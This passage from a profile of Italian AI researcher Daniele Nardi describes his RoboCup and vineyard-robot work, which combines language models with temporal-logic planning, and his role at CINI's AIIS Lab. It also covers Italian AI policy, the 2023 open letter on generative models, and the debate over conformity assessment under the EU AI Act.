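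At RoboCup 2025, the adult-sized robots played three a side, up from two, and no longer needed a person walking behind each one in case it fell. The winning robots then lost to a human team that included Rossi, an assistant professor of computer science, who found them "surprisingly fast". The robots are improving quickly, but beating eleven professionals is much harder.

### Rescue, home and farm robots

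Some of the football work carried over directly to other robots. In 2003 SPQR entered RoboCup's rescue competition, building on work with the Italian fire service. Its wheeled robots explored buildings too dangerous for people and searched for victims, and the group designed controls that let one operator manage several of them. A robot from RoboCare, a project on helping elderly people at home, came third in the home league in 2006.

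The group works with farm robots that harvest table grapes. In *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, Argenziano, Umili and colleagues (2025) designed a system that takes spoken or written instructions from a farmer and answers questions about the robot's work. Nardi is the last of the paper's four authors. The system uses language models for conversation and a logical planner for planning, because language models often make planning mistakes.

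The system works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 picks out the phrases in an instruction that refer to places, conditions or actions.
2. A second language model turns the sentence into a formula of temporal logic, which can express "always", "next" and "eventually".
3. The system matches each phrase to a term in the planner's description of the vineyard.
4. The planner works out what the robot should do in each situation, since a bunch of grapes may turn out to be ripe or unripe.

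One example tells the robot to call a support robot immediately after visiting line 1 of the vineyard, and at no other time. The formula is:

G(robot_at_line_1 ⟺ X call_support)

G means "always" and X means "at the next step". With Petri Net Plans, someone has to set out the permitted behaviour in advance, whereas here the farmer states a requirement and the planner finds the actions.

The first three steps adapt Lang2LTL, an existing tool for navigation commands. The researchers used more than 500 test sentences, about 200 on navigation and 300 on other tasks. The original tool translated 86% of the navigation sentences correctly but only 22% of the others. Adding more examples to GPT-3.5's instructions raised accuracy on the other tasks to 77%, and to 88% when the examples covered more of the vineyard's vocabulary. Navigation accuracy stayed at about 85%.

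GPT-4o answers the farmer's questions, using the plan and the description of the vineyard. The team ran 30 trials for each kind of question. "Soundness" is the share of facts in an answer that were true, and "completeness" is the share of true facts that the answer included.

| Question about | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| the present | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| the past | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| the future | 0.88 | 0.58 |

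These are good results for a prototype, but the tests were fairly easy. GPT-3.5 generated the test sentences, and the researchers checked them. A second copy of GPT-4o extracted the facts used to score the answers. Seven expert farmers tried the system in a simulator rather than in a vineyard.

The remaining translation errors matter more than the gaps in the answers. At 88% accuracy, the system misreads about one general instruction in eight, and the planner then produces a correct plan for the wrong goal. A farmer could catch the error by asking what the robot will do next, but the system's answers to such questions are the least complete. The researchers think accuracy can't rise much above 88% unless they retrain the model that writes the formulas.

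## What has he done and argued on Italian AI research and regulation?

Nardi's policy work first dealt with research funding and later with how to check that an AI system meets legal requirements. He did most of it through CINI's AIIS Lab. He published little on policy as sole author, so many of the positions below belong to the lab or to groups of authors.

### The AIIS Lab

CINI founded the lab in June 2018 with the endorsement of the DIS, the department of the Prime Minister's office that coordinates Italy's intelligence services. National security was among the lab's concerns from the start. The lab has no central site, and its members work in local groups, called nodes, at their own universities and research institutes. They run joint research projects, work with companies and advise ministries.

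In *AI for Future Italy*, Cucchiara, Giannotti and colleagues (2020) counted 55 nodes at 47 universities and research institutions, with more than 1,090 professors and researchers. CINI's undated factsheet, *Il Laboratorio Nazionale Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems*, gives 56 nodes and more than 1,100 people. Nardi's OECD profile, which is later, gives more than 1,200 researchers. These figures count members, so they don't show how many people did any work for the lab.

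Nardi succeeded Rita Cucchiara, a computer-vision researcher at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, as director of the lab in July 2021. On 25 July 2024 CINI (2024) named Carlo Sansone of the University of Naples Federico II as director for 2024–2027. Nardi therefore served one full term, and the OECD profile, which still lists him as director, is out of date.

The lab's main public event is Ital-IA, a national conference that brings researchers together with companies and officials. The 2019 edition had more than 650 participants and 400 projects, 39% of them with authors from both industry and universities. Nardi spoke as director at the opening of the 2023 plenary in Pisa, according to the programme (Ital-IA, 2023). That day's subjects included the effects of ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act, which was then close to a vote in the European Parliament. The fourth conference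 took place in Naples in May 2024, and the fifth in Trieste in June 2025, under Sansone.

### "AI for Future Italy"

*AI for Future Italy*, dated January 2020 and revised that April, sets out the lab's programme for Italian research. Nardi edited it with Cucchiara, Fosca Giannotti and Roberto Navigli, more than a year before he became director. Other members of the lab also contributed, and it isn't possible to tell which proposals were his.

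The editors thought that Italian research was good but too scattered. In 2018 Italy ranked fourth in western Europe for the number of AI papers and second, after the United Kingdom, for citations. But its laboratories were small, companies were slow to adopt their results and many young researchers left the country. The lab's survey had found more than 600 applied projects, of which industry funded 15%.

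Cucchiara and her co-editors made six recommendations, numbered from zero:

| No. | Subject | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coordination | A board of ministries and a scientific board, both based at the Prime Minister's office |
| 1 | Research | A national programme to 2030, with basic and applied projects |
| 2 | Education | AI teaching from school to retraining at work, and basic instruction for all citizens |
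| 3 | Researchers | Stable posts for young researchers, with higher pay or more research support |
| 4 | Support | A national platform for data and methods, competitions on industrial problems, incentives for firms to hire people with PhDs, and working groups on jobs, ethics and certification |
| 5 | Infrastructure | A national institute of AI, INIA |

Under the first of these, each ministry would remain responsible for its own subject. The health ministry, for example, would set priorities for AI in medicine. The coordinating centre would prevent duplication, have a regulatory role and act as Italy's contact point for AI initiatives abroad.

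The research programme would last about a decade, with projects of at least four years, so that each could train doctoral students and employ postdoctoral researchers. Applied projects would include companies and the eventual users. The editors cited as a precedent a national computer science programme of the 1980s and 1990s, which they credited with creating networks of young researchers. They thought recent large projects had involved too many participants to produce anything concrete. They wanted a few research groups to work on one topic at a time, with the funders choosing the topics, as the American defence research agency DARPA does.

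INIA was the most ambitious proposal. The editors modelled it on INFN, Italy's national institute for nuclear physics, which four universities set up in 1951 and which now has sites across the country. INIA would convert up to about twenty existing laboratories into "National Labs", attach smaller research groups to them as "Sections", and add one or a few centres with equipment open to everyone. Unlike the research programme, it would be permanent and have stable funding. It would also coordinate the evaluation and certification of AI products, a subject Nardi later returned to.

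The case for a distributed institute is that the expertise was already distributed. A single new centre would have had to recruit people from existing research groups or do without them. The comparison with physics is weaker on equipment. Particle physicists need a shared institute partly because no university can afford an accelerator. The nearest equivalent in AI is a supercomputer, and Italy already had a separate organisation, CINECA, to run those. A €240 million supercomputer called Leonardo, half funded by the EU, was on the way.

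The editors did not say how much their proposals would cost, although they cited France's €1.5 billion over four years and Germany's €3 billion over six. The lab also had an interest in the outcome, since the editors wanted researchers to be coordinated through "a single, reputable entity, i.e. CINI-AIIS", and gave the lab a seat on the scientific board.

Much of the argument was about national independence. The editors warned that without competitive systems of its own, Italy could become dependent on countries able to block its access to AI services. They also wanted a "right to research" on sensitive data, including health and defence records, but did not explain how this would fit with privacy law.

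### What Italian governments did next

Several later policies resemble these recommendations, but that is poor evidence that the recommendations influenced them. The economic development ministry had already proposed a research centre and coordination between ministries in 2019, and *AI for Future Italy* acknowledges building on the ministry's work. The research ministry had approved the national PhD programme in AI in December 2019, a month before the first version of the document. According to CINI, the lab presented the document to two ministries in July 2020, and both the economic development ministry's AI strategy and the national research plan for 2021–2027 cited it. This account comes from the lab itself, and a citation shows only that the ministries knew of the document.

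In 2021 the government formed an expert group to update the national strategy and align it with Italy's plan for spending EU pandemic-recovery money. The group could only advise, according to Registro .it, the Italian internet domain registry, whose head joined it. Three ministers would judge the result. The programme that followed in November 2021 had 24 policies on skills, research and applications. It covered three years, 2022–2024, while the lab had wanted ten.

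Recovery money also paid for FAIR (Future AI Research), a partnership of universities, research bodies and companies. It is probably the closest Italy has come to the lab's research programme. Its work is divided among institutions in different cities, with human-centred AI led from Pisa and another strand from Bologna, and some joint projects involve several institutions. Navigli coordinates one of these, on Italian language models. But unlike INFN, which is permanent, FAIR began as a project with temporary funding.

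Italy did create an AI institute, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry (AI4I) in Turin, but it is closer to the ministry's idea of a new research centre than to INIA. AI4I builds its own laboratories and hires people to run them, whereas INIA would have started from existing university laboratories. In July 2025, for instance, AI4I put Luca Laurenti in charge of a new laboratory for robust and autonomous systems, while he kept a joint position at Delft University of Technology, according to AI4I's *RIAS Lab launched* (2025).

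The next strategy, *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), from AGID, the government's agency for digital services, has chapters on research, public administration, business and training. These overlap heavily with the lab's six subjects, but almost any national AI strategy would cover those subjects.

Law 132 of September 2025 put the Prime Minister's office in charge of preparing the national strategy, an arrangement similar to the lab's recommendation on coordination. It made AGID and the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, the national authorities for AI. It also declared some uses of personal data for health research in AI to be in the public interest, a limited version of the "right to research". The law left many details to later decrees. One draft decree, accompanied by the Italian government's *Relazione illustrativa*, would adapt Italian law to the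 AI Act and set out the authorities' powers.

### The 2023 letter on generative models

The lab took its clearest political position in November 2023, while Nardi was director. EU negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act, and the French, German and Italian governments favoured codes of conduct for the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. On 26 November Italian researchers published an open letter supporting binding rules, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*.

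The signatories' main argument was economic. A small European company that builds a product on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or correct the model's faults. If the Act regulated only the finished product, that company would carry all the legal responsibility for a component it did not control. Rules for the model's developer would put some of the responsibility on the firm able to fix those faults. The signatories rejected voluntary codes because nobody can be penalised for breaking them.

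They also listed faults in the models themselves, including bias, invented answers, undisclosed training data and usefulness for disinformation. They thought the longer-term effects were hard to assess and mentioned "existential risks" to democracy, science and work.

The AIIS Lab signed as an institution, and CINI announced that it had joined. Eight other organisations are listed with it at the top, including FAIR and the Italian association for AI. The individual signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Sansone, Iocchi and Nardi's three co-editors from 2020, but not Nardi himself. As director he presumably knew of the lab's decision and may well have supported it, but the letter is evidence only of the lab's position. He could have had many reasons for not signing individually, such as thinking the lab's signature was enough.

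The final Act did impose binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Many groups across Europe were pressing for such rules, so it is impossible to isolate the letter's effect.

### Checking a system against the AI Act

Nardi's own remarks on regulation are mostly about conformity assessment, the check that a product or AI system meets the legal requirements that apply to it. The AI Act borrows its method from EU product law, as AGID (2026) explains in an introduction to the subject. For a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, it works roughly like this:

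1. The Act sets general requirements, for example on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.
2. European standards bodies turn these into detailed technical specifications, called harmonised standards.
3. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements covered by it.
4. The provider carries out the assessment itself or, in some cases, an independent organisation known as a notified body does so.

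The method depends on the second step. An engineer can test a bolt by loading it until it breaks, but the accuracy of a recruitment program depends on who applies and for which jobs. "Human oversight" has no unit of measurement, so two competent assessors could examine the same program and disagree.

Nardi raised this problem at Ital-IA 2024, where he chaired a panel on what the AI Act would mean for Italy. According to the summary in CINI's *AI Act*, he pointed out that there were no adequate tools for assessing conformity in a scientifically valid way, and suggested standardisation as a possible solution. This was very likely his own view, and not just a chair's way of starting a discussion, because he returned to the subject that autumn.

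Massimiliano Pucciarelli of AGID broadly agreed. He argued that assessors need agreed rules to test against, the right skills, and a way to control data quality.

Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, doubted that certification would work. He thought it had been complicated and ineffective under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He argued that products reach the market faster than anyone can certify them, and that rules can be obsolete soon after they take effect. Large companies can afford the process, but small ones may end up operating outside the law. He preferred accountability, which makes companies responsible for following general principles in their decisions.

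CINI's president, Ernesto Damiani, expected no real certification of AI either. He argued that large language models had changed what people use AI for, and that the usual criteria no longer fitted. Instead, companies would be obliged to comply, authorities would check that they did, and universities could help with training and advice. Antonio Palumbo, speaking for industry in Naples, said many companies were following their own values because the certification criteria were vague.

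Gabriele Mazzini, whom the summary calls the "architect" of the AI Act, agreed with Damiani that the producer remains responsible even when a notified body is involved. But he thought the approach used for medical devices could work for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration had been looking since 2017 at how to assess products that keep learning after they go on sale. Scorza replied that medical devices have relatively few makers, whereas almost anyone can make an AI system.

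Scorza's points about cost and speed are strong, and they show that a good standard could still arrive too late or cost too much for a small firm. But accountability does not remove the problem Nardi raises, because a company that must answer for its system's accuracy still needs a sound way to measure it, and so does an authority that wants to prove the company wrong. Damiani's distinction between conformity and certification does not provide one either.

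In October 2024 Nardi presented a project on this subject by CINI and Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, which checks that testing and certification organisations are competent. In his slides, *Norme tecniche e valutazione della conformità accreditata* (2024), he described the AI Act as a balance between technological innovation and fundamental rights. He worked on the project with Domenico Bloisi and Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi in the Sapienza group and with Sansone, Stefano Marrone and Lidia Marassi in Naples. The same six people wrote a paper on the lab's work on responsible and reliable AI for the 2025 conference, listed in researchr's *Ital-IA 2025* (2025). Nardi therefore stayed involved after Sansone replaced him.

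Both Nardi's concern and Scorza's proved justified. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the EU then postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

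### Intrinsic and perceived trustworthiness

*A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (2024), which Nardi wrote with Bisconti, Letizia Aquilino and Antonella Marchetti, distinguishes intrinsic trustworthiness, which depends on the system's own properties, such as how reliably it does its job, from perceived trustworthiness, which depends on the person observing it. Nardi and his co-authors argue that this perception is affected by how transparent the system seems, how much human oversight there appears to be, and whether the observer attributes its behaviour to the machine or to the people behind it.

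Suppose two harvesting robots make the same number of mistakes, but only one explains why it leaves a bunch of grapes on the vine. Their intrinsic trustworthiness could be the same, yet a farmer may well trust the one that explains itself more. A very reliable robot can also seem untrustworthy if it behaves in ways the farmer doesn't expect.

The paper connects the two through the gap between expected and observed behaviour. When a system does something unexpected, the observer becomes less certain about what it will do next, and their trust in it changes. The paper proposes a formal scheme for measuring this. The scheme is theoretical, and the hard part in practice would be measuring people's expectations.

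The distinction is useful for regulation because a certificate can raise a system's perceived trustworthiness without improving the system. If the test behind it is poor, people may trust the system more than they should. This makes Nardi's demand for scientifically valid assessment more pressing. The paper is joint work, so its argument can't be credited to him alone.

### The OECD group and wider risks

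Nardi represents academia on the OECD's expert group. His profile doesn't describe any contribution to the group's work, and his membership doesn't mean he shares the OECD's positions.

Nardi does not appear to have given an interview on AI policy in 2025 or 2026, or to have said publicly whether he thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The 2023 letter mentions existential risks, but he did not sign it personally, so it can't be taken as a statement of his view.
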